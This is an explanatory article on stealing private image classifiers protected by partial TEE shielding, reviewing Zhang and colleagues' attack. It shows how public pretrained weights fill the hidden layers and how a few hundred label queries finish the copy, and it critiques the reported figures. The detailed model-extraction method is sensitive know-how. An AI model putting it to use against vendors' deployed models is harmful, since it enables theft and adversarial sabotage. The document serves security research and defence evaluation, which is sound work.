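# Rebuilding the shielded part of a neural network from public pretrained weights

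## What does partial shielding hide, and what does it leave exposed?

Partial shielding is meant to protect a private neural network that runs on a customer's own phone, camera or computer. The vendor keeps a small part of the network inside secure hardware that the device's owner cannot read, and leaves the rest readable on an ordinary processor. Research papers call this TEE-shielded DNN partition, after the trusted execution environment (the secure hardware) and the deep neural network it shields. Its designers assumed that the readable part is of little use without the shielded part. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on five designs in *No Privacy Left Outside* and found that it fails when the attacker has a public model. Such an attacker can replace the shielded part with layers from the public model, train the combined network briefly on a few of the private model's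 answers, and get a copy almost as good as the original.

### Layers, weights and public ancestors

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list for the layer after it. In an image classifier, a picture goes in at one end and a score for each possible label comes out at the other. Shen, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *SOTER*, divide the operations inside the layers into linear and non-linear ones. A linear operation multiplies the input by a table of stored numbers, the weights, and adds up the products. A non-linear operation applies some other rule. The most common of these, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero and has no weights at all. One step through the network is therefore

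$$a_{\text{new}} = f(W a + b),$$

where $a$ is the incoming list, $W$ the weights, $b$ a short list of offsets and $f$ the non-linear rule. Almost everything worth stealing is in $W$. In MobileNets, a family of small image networks for phones, the linear layers hold about 95% of the stored numbers and take up 99% of the running time, by the count of Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *ShadowNet*.

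Developers often don't train a network's weights from scratch. They download a network that somebody else has already trained on a large public dataset (pretraining) and continue training it on their own private data (fine-tuning). *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as common practice, since companies publish trained models for free and starting from one saves a small developer most of the cost of training. The finished network is private, but anyone can download the public network it was built from.

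A model in the vendor's data centre exposes only its answers, but a model on a customer's device is a file on a machine the vendor doesn't control. *SoK*, a survey of AI security on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes how an attacker can extract the whole model by taking the app apart or copying the device's memory. This may not take much skill. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier study of mobile apps in which 41% of the models were stored unencrypted in the app package. Encrypting the file gives only limited protection, because the app has to decrypt the model to run it, and an attacker can then copy the weights from memory.

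### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read. Intel's version, SGX, reserves a protected region of memory, called an enclave, for a single program. Arm's TrustZone, the usual version in phones and small devices, divides the whole system into a "Normal World" for ordinary software and a "Secure World" with its own tiny operating system. Vendors already use TrustZone to guard encryption keys and copy-protected films. They can also check remotely that the secure area is running the right code before they send it anything secret.

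Putting the entire model on the secure side cuts it off from the graphics processor (GPU) and can make it up to 50 times slower, according to Zhang and colleagues. Space is also limited. On the development board that Sun and colleagues used, the secure side had 14 MB free for applications, while AlexNet, an old and simple image classifier, needs 242 MB.

Some GPUs have their own secure mode. Li and colleagues put the price of one, Nvidia's H100, at about $30,000 in June 2024, compared with less than $2,000 for a consumer card without the feature. *ASGARD* (2025) argues that designs that shield the whole model either run only on the main processor or need substantial changes to the proprietary code that drives the accelerator.

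### Five ways to divide a model

So researchers looked for a small part of the model that would be enough to hide. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 published systems and set five aside, three of them because they cannot protect a model's weights from theft. They sorted the remaining ten into five kinds and picked one of each to attack.

**Last layers.** *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) addresses membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in the training data. The late layers of an image network reveal more about the training records because they respond to the specific task, while early layers respond to general features such as colour. With only the output layer inside TrustZone, the attack did no better than guessing, and the overhead on the device was about 3%.

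**First layers.** Elgamal and Nahrstedt (2020), in *Serdab*, started from the opposite end because they had a different secret to keep. Their example is a homeowner who sends security-camera footage to a rented server for analysis. As a picture passes through the layers, the intermediate results look less and less like the picture. If the first few layers run in an enclave, the server's operator never sees anything recognisable. (Serdab can also spread a network over several enclaves and expose no layer. The variant at issue here hands the later layers to an ordinary processor.)

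**Largest weights.** Magnitude, a system from 2022, hides the individual weights with the largest absolute values, wherever they are in the network, along with the ReLU layers. Li and colleagues trace the idea to the observation that adding noise to just a few of a model's weights makes its performance collapse.

**Random middle layers.** SOTER hides a random selection of layers and lightly disguises the rest. The secure hardware multiplies each exposed layer's weights $W$ by a secret number $\mu$, so the attacker sees $\mu W$. A linear layer's output is proportional to its weights, so the GPU returns $\mu$ times the correct output, and the secure hardware divides by $\mu$ to recover it.

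**Non-linear layers, with the linear ones in disguise.** ShadowNet goes furthest in what it hands over. Every linear layer runs outside, and the secure hardware keeps the cheap non-linear steps. The unit of disguise is the filter, a small block of weights that the layer slides across the image. For each filter $w_i$ the attacker sees only

$$\hat{w}_i = \lambda_i w_i + f_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is a secret random factor and $f_i$ a secret random mask. The secure hardware subtracts the mask's contribution from the result and divides by $\lambda_i$. Since a ReLU layer has no weights, hiding it conceals none of the vendor's training. The protection rests almost entirely on the disguise, which Zhang and colleagues went on to undo.

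All five systems have a dial (ShadowNet's is the strength of its disguise), and results depend on where the tester sets it. Zhang and colleagues followed the original papers and arrived at these settings:

| System | Hidden in the test | Readable in the test | What its designers set out to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | the last (classification) layer | every earlier layer | training records |
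| Serdab | the first four layers | every later layer | the user's video |
| Magnitude | the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, plus ReLU layers | the other 99% of weights | the model |
| SOTER | 20% of layers, chosen at random | the other layers, each scaled by a secret number | the model, and the correctness of its answers |
| ShadowNet | all ReLU layers | all convolution layers, disguised | the model |

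The attacker starts with most of the network in every case. With DarkneTZ, Serdab and Magnitude, the exposed weights are the real ones.

The right-hand column matters for judging these schemes fairly. Nobody in Serdab's original setting is trying to steal weights, and Shen and colleagues had already pointed out that protecting a user's data is a separate goal from protecting a model. A successful theft from a Serdab-style split shows that hiding the first layers is a poor way to guard a model, but it does not refute anything Elgamal and Nahrstedt claimed. DarkneTZ is a less clear case, because its designers refer to "model privacy" in general but measured only membership inference. Magnitude, SOTER and ShadowNet were all meant to stop model theft, so the test is fair for them.

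### The promise under test

The strict promise of partial shielding is that an attacker can learn nothing from the exposed part that they couldn't learn from the model's answers. Sun and colleagues make nearly this promise for ShadowNet, but they allow some facts about the architecture to leak, such as the number and type of linear layers. The looser version, which Li and colleagues take to be the field's general assumption, is that the exposed part does not leak *much* more than the answers do.

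The evidence for the looser version came mostly from experiments in which a designer played the attacker, took the exposed part, retrained the missing part and checked that the resulting copy was poor. But some of these experiments used a rather weak attacker. Zhang and colleagues note that the tests behind DarkneTZ and Magnitude didn't give the attacker public pretrained models, which is an odd omission if the vendor probably built the product from one.

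Checking the promise of "no more than the answers" requires expressing it in numbers, and Zhang and colleagues use two baselines to do this. From here on, the *victim model* is the private model under attack and the *substitute model* is the attacker's copy.

- In the **black-box baseline**, the whole victim sits in secure hardware and only its predicted labels come out. The attacker knows which public model matches the victim and may start training from it, but has no victim weights to copy. This is the best protection that partial shielding could hope to match.
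- In the **no-shield baseline**, every weight is readable. The attacker copies the file and has no training to do.

If a defence works as claimed, the attacker's result should be close to the black-box baseline. If it is close to the no-shield baseline, the secure hardware gives the vendor very little protection. The black-box attacker also has the public model, so the gap between the black-box result and the result against a partly shielded model comes from the exposed weights.

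Three measures describe how good the substitute is:

- **Stealing accuracy** is the share of held-out test inputs that the substitute classifies correctly. It matters most to a thief who simply wants a working product.
- **Fidelity** is the share of test inputs on which substitute and victim give the same answer, right or wrong. If the victim takes a certain cat for a dog and the substitute does too, fidelity goes up and accuracy does not.
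- **Transferability** concerns adversarial inputs, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a model give a wrong answer. The attacker crafts them on the substitute, where every weight is visible, and then tries them on the victim. Transferability is the share that fools the victim as well. Zhang and colleagues used a standard recipe for this (projected gradient descent, in seven small steps) and allowed no single input value to change by more than 0.03.

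Transferability is the relevant measure when the concern is sabotage rather than piracy, because a substitute too inaccurate to sell could still work well for developing inputs that fool the original.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in these studies owns the device, or has taken it over, and controls its operating system. They can read everything outside the secure hardware: the exposed weights and whatever passes between the secure area and the GPU. They can also download any public model. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker can use methods from earlier research to work out the victim's architecture, or an equivalent one, from the exposed part and the outputs. This seems a mild assumption when most of the layers are exposed.

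The attacker faces two limits. The first is the query budget, the number of inputs for which the attacker may collect the victim's answers. Zhang and colleagues keep it below 1% of the training set's size. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images, that means fewer than 500 answers, whereas black-box theft usually takes tens of thousands.

The other limit is that each answer is only a label. The victim returns "cat" rather than "cat, 83%; dog, 12%", so the attacker learns much less from each answer. To show that this is realistic, Zhang and colleagues looked at the three most downloaded Android apps for each of eight tasks, such as text recognition and face tracking, and found that all 24 return only labels. The list has only 20 different names, because some face-recognition apps appear under two or three tasks. It also doesn't cover software whose output is a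 number or a paragraph of text.

The attacker is assumed not to target the secure hardware itself. Zhang and colleagues rule out side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or memory-access patterns. Li and colleagues also exclude physical attacks that tamper with the chip's voltage or exploit electromagnetic effects, because they judge that these take more time and effort than the stolen model may be worth. Real secure hardware has had weaknesses of both sorts. Leaving them out favours the defender, so better-built secure hardware would not have prevented an attack that succeeds under these rules.

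## How does an attacker rebuild the hidden layers from public weights?

The attacker begins with a network that is missing its shielded part. Zhang and colleagues automated the whole attack except for the preparation, in which a person still has to study the particular defence, work out the victim's architecture, choose the public model and decide where each exposed weight belongs.

### Working out the architecture

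The attacker first needs to know how many layers the network has, their types and sizes, and how they connect. Much of this can be read on the device. The dimensions of a layer's weight table depend on the lengths of its input and output, and each layer's output has to fit the next layer's input. The attacker can therefore work out the lengths of a hidden layer's input and output from the readable layers on either side. If the hidden layer is the last one, the input length comes from the layer before it, and the output length is the number of different labels the app can return.

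The more consecutive layers are hidden, the more the attacker has to guess. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker guesses correctly and don't test this. The gap in the evidence is small, because a vendor who fine-tunes a well-known public network usually keeps its architecture.

### Recognising the public ancestor

One architecture can have many sets of weights, because different organisations train the same design separately. The attacker wants the set the vendor started from.

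An attacker who can read some of the victim's weights can easily test whether a public model is its ancestor. Fine-tuning starts from the ancestor's weights and adjusts them, so the exposed weights should be much closer to the ancestor's than to those of an unrelated network. The comparison requires no queries to the victim. Zhang and colleagues use this similarity to attack ShadowNet, which also shuffles the filters within a layer. They match each filter to the nearest one in the same layer of the public model, which recovers the correct position for more than 95% of the filters.

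An attacker can also recognise the ancestor from labels alone. This bears on the black-box baseline, which assumes that the attacker knows the matching public model without seeing any of the victim's weights. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, showed one way to do it. For each candidate public model, the attacker takes an ordinary picture $x$ and constructs a second picture $x'$ that the candidate can hardly tell apart from the first:

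$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \lVert F(\tilde{x}) - F(x) \rVert_2 .$$

Here $F(x)$ is the list of numbers that the candidate computes for $x$ just before its final classification layers. The attacker runs a search on their own computer that adjusts the pixels of $\tilde{x}$ until $F(\tilde{x})$ nearly equals $F(x)$. The second picture may look like noise to a person, but a victim that inherited the candidate's layers will compute nearly the same list for both pictures and will probably give them the same label. Matching labels are less likely if the victim was built from a different model. The attacker sends the victim such pairs for every candidate and picks the candidate with the highest share of matching labels, or none if no share reaches a set threshold.

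Chen and colleagues tried this with seven candidates and 126 victims trained on six tasks. With 50 pairs per candidate, they identified the right ancestor for all 126 victims, but this took 700 queries, more than the whole budget of 500 for a training set of 50,000 images. With ten pairs per candidate, or 140 queries, they identified the right ancestor for 120.

These victims were easy cases because their inherited layers were frozen and only the new classification layers had changed in training. Accuracy tended to fall as Chen and colleagues let more of the inherited layers change. The evidence weakened most for networks such as ResNet18 that use batch normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the data and so shift when the training data changes. The test also correctly returned "none" for only 13 of the 18 victims whose real ancestor was missing from the candidates.

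A vendor can interfere with these queries. When Chen and colleagues randomly cropped each picture before it reached the victim, the test found the right ancestor for 13 of 21 victims instead of all 21. The cropping also lowered the victims' average accuracy from 77.5% to 72.3%, a large loss for hiding a model's origin. Cropping doesn't stop an attacker who compares exposed weights.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether knowing the ancestor helps a thief who has no exposed weights. They copied four CIFAR-10 classifiers, starting from different public models. The copies that shared the victim's ancestor had higher accuracy and fidelity, but only once the thief had at least 10,000 answers, twenty times the number considered here.

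### Filling the gaps

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights of a network in a fixed order. The mask $m$ is a list of the same length, with a 1 wherever the attacker can read the victim's weight and a 0 wherever the secure hardware hides it. The *initial substitute*, the copy before any training, is then

$$\theta_{\text{init}} = m \odot \theta_{\text{victim}} + (1 - m) \odot \theta_{\text{public}},$$

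where $\odot$ means multiplying position by position. Each position gets its number from the victim if the attacker can read it there, and from the public model otherwise.

The two baselines are the extreme cases of this formula. The initial substitute is the victim if the mask is 1 everywhere, which is the no-shield baseline, and the public model if the mask is 0 everywhere, as in the black-box baseline.

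Subtracting the initial substitute from the victim shows how far off it is:

$$\theta_{\text{victim}} - \theta_{\text{init}} = (1 - m) \odot (\theta_{\text{victim}} - \theta_{\text{public}}).$$

The bracket on the right is the *fine-tuning difference*, the change that the vendor's private training made to the public weights. The initial substitute therefore matches the vendor's model exactly in the exposed places and is off by the fine-tuning difference in the hidden ones. If the vendor froze a layer during fine-tuning, that difference is zero, and putting the layer in secure hardware protects nothing because the attacker can download the same weights.

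The mask depends on the defence. DarkneTZ, Serdab and SOTER hide whole layers, so the mask is constant within each layer and the attacker swaps in complete layers from the public model. Magnitude hides individual weights, so the mask varies within a layer and the attacker takes each missing weight from the same position in the public model. For ShadowNet, the mask is 1 at every convolution weight once the attacker has undone the disguise. In that case, the attacker uses the public model mainly to work out the order of the filters.

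### An example with 100 classes

Suppose a vendor has fine-tuned ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images, 500 in each of 100 classes. The vendor hides only the last layer, as in the test of DarkneTZ.

That layer receives a list of 512 numbers and turns it into 100 scores, one per class. It needs one weight for each pair of input and score, plus one offset per score:

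$$512 \times 100 + 100 = 51{,}300 .$$

The secure hardware hides about 0.46% of the network's roughly 11.2 million weights. The attacker copies the other 99.54% straight from the device.

The public model can't supply the weights for the last layer. A public ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, so its last layer has 513,000 weights and the wrong shape. Even a public model with 100 classes wouldn't help if the classes were different, because each row of weights in the last layer belongs to one class. A row trained to recognise teapots is a poor starting point for recognising whales. The vendor had the same problem. Chen and colleagues describe the usual workflow, in which the developer keeps the early layers of the public model and adds new classification layers on top. The attacker also has to start the last layer from fresh values,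 which replace $\theta_{\text{public}}$ in the formula.

So against this defence, the public model contributes no weights to the copy. The attacker's advantage over the black-box baseline comes from the victim's fine-tuned layers, which the vendor left unshielded.

The same network looks different under the other masks:

| Defence | Hidden weights in this ResNet18 | What the attacker puts there at the start |
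|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ: the last layer | 51,300 (0.46%) | fresh values |
| Serdab: the first four layers | 120,000 (1.1%) | the public model's first four layers |
| Magnitude: the largest 1% of weights | about 112,000 (1%) | public weights from the same positions |
| SOTER: 20% of layers, or four out of 21 | 87,000 to 8.3 million (0.8% to 74%), depending on the draw | the matching public layers |

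These counts assume the standard ResNet18 design and treat each convolution as one layer. If Magnitude or SOTER hides weights in the last layer, the attacker needs fresh values for those too. The range for SOTER is wide because layers vary in size from about 8,000 weights to about 2.4 million. Serdab's split hides more than twice as many weights as DarkneTZ's, but the attacker has a sensible first guess for every weight Serdab hides.

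### Collecting answers and training on them

The budget of 1% of the training set allows at most 500 queries, or five pictures per class if they are spread evenly, compared with the vendor's 500 per class. The attacker runs the pictures through the app and records the labels it returns. The attacker doesn't need to know what the pictures show, because the aim is to imitate the victim model, including its mistakes.

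Training then looks for weights that make the victim's labels as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\theta} \; -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \text{starting from } \theta_{\text{init}},$$

where $y_i$ is the victim's label for picture $x_i$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the substitute gives to that label. This is the ordinary way to train a classifier. Only the starting point and the source of the labels are special.

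Five pictures per class sounds like far too few for learning 51,300 weights. It looks less hopeless when one follows a single training step. Let $h_i$ be the list of 512 numbers that the copied layers compute for picture $i$, and let $w_k$ be the row of last-layer weights for class $k$. If the last layer starts at zero, the substitute gives every class a probability of 1/100. A step over all 500 pictures then adds to $w_k$ a multiple of

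$$\sum_{y_i = k} 0.99\, h_i \; - \sum_{y_i \neq k} 0.01\, h_i \;=\; 4.95 \left( \bar{h}_k - \bar{h}_{\text{rest}} \right),$$

since $5 \times 0.99$ and $495 \times 0.01$ both equal 4.95. Here $\bar{h}_k$ is the average list for the five pictures in class $k$, and $\bar{h}_{\text{rest}}$ is the average for the other 495.

After one step, each row of weights is a rough template of its class, made up of what its five pictures have in common minus what the other pictures have in common. A new picture gets the label of the template it fits best. Real training takes many smaller steps and can also adjust the earlier layers, but the principle is the same. The method works if pictures of the same class already produce similar lists, and the vendor has trained the network on 50,000 images to make sure they do.

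The attacker gets a last layer that gives the same label as the vendor's for many of the same pictures, but with different weights. This is enough for a thief who wants a working product. One label out of 100 carries at most $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, so 500 labels carry at most about 3,300 bits, which is far too little to determine the 51,300 separate numbers in the vendor's layer.

When the gap is at the front, as with Serdab, the public model's first layers pass slightly wrong lists to the victim's later layers, and training has to correct the mismatch between the two parts. No layer has to be trained from scratch unless the attacker is unlucky and has the wrong public model.

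The training is short. Zhang and colleagues use the code and settings of an earlier attack, Knockoff Nets, which process 64 pictures at a time. One pass through 500 answers therefore takes eight steps, compared with 782 for the full CIFAR-100 training set.

A finished substitute also gives the attacker confidence scores, which the victim model does not reveal. Zhang and colleagues use these scores for membership inference, training a second, simpler classifier to predict from them whether a record was in the victim's training data. This works to the extent that the substitute, like the victim, is more confident about records the victim was trained on.

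### Where the attack came from

The training half of the attack dates from 2019, when Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz published Knockoff Nets, a method for copying a model behind an online service. In their setting, the attacker sees no weights and doesn't know the architecture or the training data. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes an attacker who starts from a public pretrained model, sends ImageNet pictures to the service and trains the model on the replies. The service returns a probability for every class, which gives the attacker more information than the single label available in the later attack.

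Public weights mattered even then. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), Knockoff Nets worked well when the copy's architecture differed from the victim's, as long as both came from pretrained networks. The method remains a standard tool, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two extraction attacks. Model theft soon spread to language models. Another survey, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), lists *Thieves of Sesame Street* (2020), in which Krishna, Tomar and colleagues attacked services built on BERT, a public language model.

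The idea of training a copy around stolen pieces of the original came from hardware security. Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021), in *DeepSteal*, used a weakness in computer memory to leak some of the bits that make up a victim's weights. They had to build a model from very uneven information, so they sorted the weights into three groups:

- If they had all eight bits of a weight, they copied it and froze it during training.
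- If they had only its leading bits, they knew a range that contained the weight. They started it in the middle of that range and added a penalty to the training objective for moving away from the middle.
- If they had nothing useful, they started it at a random value.

Rakin and colleagues obtained the leading bit of about 90% of the weights in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. This bit shows whether a weight is positive or negative. Using only those bits and 4,096 correctly labelled images, about 8% of the victim's training set, they trained a substitute that reached 88.65% accuracy, compared with 93.16% for the victim. Their attacker had no access to the victim's answers. Knowing the signs of the weights evidently helped a lot, but the training data helped too.

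Zhang and colleagues combined these two lines of work. They took the public starting point and the training on the victim's outputs from Knockoff Nets, and they built the substitute around real victim weights, as Rakin and colleagues did. *DeepSteal* starts an unknown weight at random, but Zhang and colleagues use the public model's weight for the same position whenever there is one. They also used far less data, and their attacker doesn't need a memory fault to obtain the exposed weights.

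Zhang and colleagues also added the choice of target. They ran the same procedure against all five kinds of partial shielding, changing only the mask and, where necessary, removing a disguise.

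## How close does the rebuilt model come to the original?

In the ResNet18 example, the attacker had every layer of the victim except the last, and at most 500 of the victim's answers to learn that layer from. Zhang and colleagues found that the resulting copy classified 70.11% of the CIFAR-100 test pictures correctly, compared with 79.94% for the victim and 15.41% for a copy made with the same query budget but none of the victim's weights.

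Of the five defences, hiding the last layer protected the model best on this task. Against the other four, the copies scored between 74.84% and 79.28%.

### Sixty attacks

The main experiment combines three networks, four tasks and five defences. AlexNet is the oldest and least accurate network, ResNet18 is the one from the example, and VGG16 is a much larger design. The first two tasks are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The third, STL10, is a smaller collection of images of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The fourth, UTKFace, contains about 22,000 photographs of faces, which the model sorts into four racial groups. Zhang and colleagues trained one victim for each of the twelve combinations of network and task, starting each from a public model, and then attacked it behind each defence.

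These measurements cover small image classifiers and date from 2023 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues published them at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. The designers of TensorShield, a later defence, reran the comparison in 2025. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describe attacks on disguised language-model weights.

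The table gives the stealing accuracy in per cent for each case:

| Network and task | Black-box | DarkneTZ | Serdab | Magnitude | SOTER | ShadowNet | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 24.38 | 77.15 | 63.58 | 65.97 | 76.90 | 83.57 | 83.72 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 10.68 | 41.57 | 46.48 | 47.86 | 50.83 | 56.43 | 56.60 |
| AlexNet, STL10 | 15.26 | 75.17 | 69.06 | 73.67 | 37.60 | 35.98 | 76.55 |
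| AlexNet, UTKFace | 48.62 | 88.74 | 82.92 | 86.65 | 58.86 | 73.93 | 90.01 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 19.88 | 87.55 | 93.94 | 89.92 | 92.61 | 91.58 | 95.91 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 15.41 | 70.11 | 78.01 | 74.84 | 79.28 | 78.51 | 81.63 |
| ResNet18, STL10 | 21.66 | 86.03 | 85.05 | 77.08 | 80.83 | 84.38 | 87.45 |
| ResNet18, UTKFace | 45.41 | 85.65 | 84.65 | 64.99 | 76.43 | 89.42 | 90.78 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 14.62 | 87.76 | 91.34 | 87.35 | 81.52 | 90.67 | 92.95 |
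| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 10.93 | 63.68 | 72.19 | 68.82 | 66.06 | 72.85 | 72.78 |
| VGG16, STL10 | 18.97 | 89.17 | 89.33 | 84.33 | 89.46 | 89.43 | 90.03 |
| VGG16, UTKFace | 45.46 | 87.60 | 89.60 | 90.28 | 87.30 | 91.14 | 91.51 |

In 34 of the 60 attacks, the rebuilt model's accuracy was higher than the original's or within five points of it. That would probably satisfy an attacker who wants a working product.

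A vendor wants to know something slightly different, namely how much the secure hardware achieved. One way to express this is the share of the gap between the two baselines that the attacker recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{copy}} - A_{\text{black-box}}}{A_{\text{no shield}} - A_{\text{black-box}}},$$

where $A$ stands for stealing accuracy. A share of zero means that the defence worked as well as shielding the whole model. A share of one means that it might as well not have been there.

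For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the gap is 66.22 points (81.63 − 15.41). Against Serdab, the attacker recovers 62.60 of those points, or about 95%. The share is about 83% against DarkneTZ, 90% against Magnitude, 95% against ShadowNet and 96% against SOTER. VGG16 is even easier to copy. Across its four tasks combined, the attacker recovers at least 91% of the gap against every defence.

None of the five defences is reliably the best, since each has the lowest stealing accuracy in at least one row of the table. DarkneTZ has the lowest for all three networks on CIFAR-100, which fits the worked example, with its five pictures per class. On STL10, which has ten classes, the attacker recovered about 98% of the gap against DarkneTZ. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 also has ten and the attacker recovered only 89% to 93% there.

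Differences of a point or two between defences are too small to rely on, because Zhang and colleagues report one figure per case, with no spread over repeated runs. In the no-shield column, an attacker who copies the victim's file should get exactly the victim's accuracy, but the unshielded copy of ResNet18 scores 81.63% on CIFAR-100 and the victim 79.94%. On UTKFace, the unshielded copy is 3.81 points more accurate than the victim, yet the two disagree on only 3.04% of the test pictures. Those two figures can't both describe the same two models on the same pictures, so at least some of the figures must come from separate runs. These problems matter little when the gap is 66 points.

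### The trouble with "four times the baseline"

Zhang and colleagues summarise their results differently. They divide the accuracy of each copy by the accuracy of the matching black-box copy, and average these ratios over the twelve cases. The averages for the five defences run from 3.76 to 4.28, and the average with no shield is 4.28. (The 4.28 belongs to ShadowNet and seems to be a slip, because the twelve ratios behind it average 3.98.)

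Compared with the no-shield average, the defences barely reduced the attacker's success. But two of the AlexNet results show that the ratios are a poor guide to how successful an individual theft was.

- Against SOTER on STL10, the copy scored 37.60% and the black-box copy 15.26%, a ratio of 2.46.
- Against DarkneTZ on UTKFace, the copy scored 88.74% and the black-box copy 48.62%, a ratio of 1.83.

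The ratios rank the two attacks in the wrong order. The attack on SOTER has the higher ratio, but it recovered only 36% of the gap, and its copy gets nearly two in three pictures wrong. The attack with the lower ratio recovered 97% of the gap, and its copy is almost as good as the original.

The high baseline on UTKFace limits the ratio. The dataset's four groups are unequal in size, so a model that always named the largest would be right well over 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among equal groups. The black-box copies score around 46%, and they may have learned little more than to name the largest group. With a baseline of 46%, even a perfect copy would have a ratio of less than 2.2.

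A baseline close to chance has the opposite effect. The black-box copy of VGG16 scored 14.62% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. That is low for a copy that started from a pretrained network and had several hundred answers to train on, and more careful training might raise it. If it reached 30%, the ratio for DarkneTZ would fall from 6.0 to 2.9, although the copy rebuilt from DarkneTZ would be as good as before. The share recovered would fall only from 93% to 92%.

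The ratio also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. In the extended version of their study, from November 2024, Li and colleagues give DarkneTZ's ratio on ResNet34, a deeper relative of ResNet18, as 3.47, which is roughly the result of averaging the accuracies before dividing. Dividing first and then averaging, as they do in their main table, gives 4.38 from the same eight numbers.

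The extended study covers 20 cases instead of twelve, and its average ratios for the five defences run from 3.85 to 4.56, with 4.57 for no shield. The stealing accuracies themselves are not new. The additional eight cases, with ResNet34 and VGG19 as the victims, were already in the appendix of the 2023 paper. The next table sets the printed ratios beside the share of the gap recovered, adding up the points over all the cases:

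| Defence | Ratio, 12 cases | Share recovered, 12 cases | Ratio, 20 cases | Share recovered, 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | 3.92 | 90% | 4.27 | 92% |
| Serdab | 4.03 | 91% | 4.10 | 88% |
| Magnitude | 3.91 | 86% | 3.85 | 79% |
| SOTER | 3.76 | 82% | 4.20 | 88% |
| ShadowNet | 4.28 (recalculated: 3.98) | 90% | 4.56 (recalculated: 4.39) | 94% |
| No shield | 4.28 | 100% | 4.57 | 100% |

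SOTER looks like the strongest defence in the first two columns of figures, and Magnitude in the last two. The ranking changes with the addition of two more networks from the same families, so it isn't much help to a vendor choosing between the five defences. The changes come largely from a few cases in which the attack went badly.

### Where the attack failed

Across the 20 cases there were 100 attacks, and in seven of them the attacker recovered less than half of the gap.

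Three of the seven involve AlexNet. On STL10, the copy scored 37.60% against SOTER and 35.98% against ShadowNet, compared with 76.55% for the unshielded copy. On UTKFace, the copy scored 58.86% against SOTER, only ten points above the black-box baseline. ShadowNet also protected the model better than usual on UTKFace, although the attacker still recovered 61% of the gap.

SOTER and ShadowNet are the two defences that disguise the exposed weights. STL10 and UTKFace have smaller training sets than the CIFAR collections, so a budget of 1% gives the attacker fewer answers. Perhaps the attacker removed the disguise imperfectly and then had too few answers to repair the damage. This is only a guess, since Zhang and colleagues don't discuss these cases. The disguise doesn't always hinder the attack on AlexNet, since on CIFAR-10 the copy made from ShadowNet's exposed weights gave the same label as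 the victim for every test picture.

Excluding the two AlexNet cases, where the attack did poorly, the attacker recovered 97.5% of the gap over ShadowNet's other ten cases. This fits better with Zhang and colleagues' judgment that ShadowNet is the weakest of the five.

Magnitude accounts for three more of the failures, and Serdab for one:

| Victim | Defence | Black-box | Copy | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
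| ResNet18, UTKFace | Magnitude | 45.41% | 64.99% | 90.78% |
| ResNet34, UTKFace | Magnitude | 46.16% | 45.87% | 87.65% |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | Magnitude | 12.07% | 14.31% | 91.05% |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | Serdab | 12.07% | 30.88% | 91.05% |

In the two middle rows, the vendor hid the largest 1% of the weights, and the attacker gained almost nothing from the other 99%. Taken at face value, these results strongly favor partial shielding.

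This is unlikely to be a general effect. With the same network and defence, the attacker's copy scored 74.68% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many pictures of each. On CIFAR-10 with VGG19, the copy scored 82.66% against Magnitude. A training run that went wrong would produce this pattern. Alternatively, ResNet34 may really be sensitive to losing its largest weights, and the attacker's training may only sometimes make up for the loss. Repeated runs could distinguish the two explanations. Until somebody does them, a vendor cannot know in advance whether the defence would work as well on a new product.

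### Copying the mistakes as well

Fidelity is the share of test pictures for which the copy and the victim give the same prediction. Averaged over the 20 cases, it ranges from 77% for Magnitude to 93% for ShadowNet, compared with 24% for black-box and 98% for no shield.

The DarkneTZ copy of ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 is about ten points less accurate than its victim but disagrees with it on 24% of the pictures. The disagreement is larger than the accuracy gap because it includes pictures that both models get wrong in different ways and pictures that only the copy gets right. A last layer learned from a few hundred answers will separate the classes somewhat differently from the vendor's layer, even when both receive the same inputs.

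Sometimes the copy is more accurate than the original. The SOTER copy of ResNet34 scored 93.10% on CIFAR-10, two percentage points more than the original, and agreed with it on 93.72% of the pictures. This copy would satisfy someone who only wanted to steal a working classifier, but it is a little less useful for predicting the original's errors than its accuracy suggests.

Transferability is the share of adversarial inputs made on a copy that also fool the victim. For black-box copies, it ranges from 4% to 27%. For rebuilt models, it was above 80% in 76 of 80 attacks on DarkneTZ, Magnitude, SOTER and ShadowNet, and usually at or very near 100%.

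Serdab can't be included in this comparison because the 20 transferability figures that Zhang and colleagues report for it match its 20 fidelity figures to the second decimal. Somebody probably copied the wrong column. The transferability figures are most likely the missing ones, since the numbers look plausible as fidelities.

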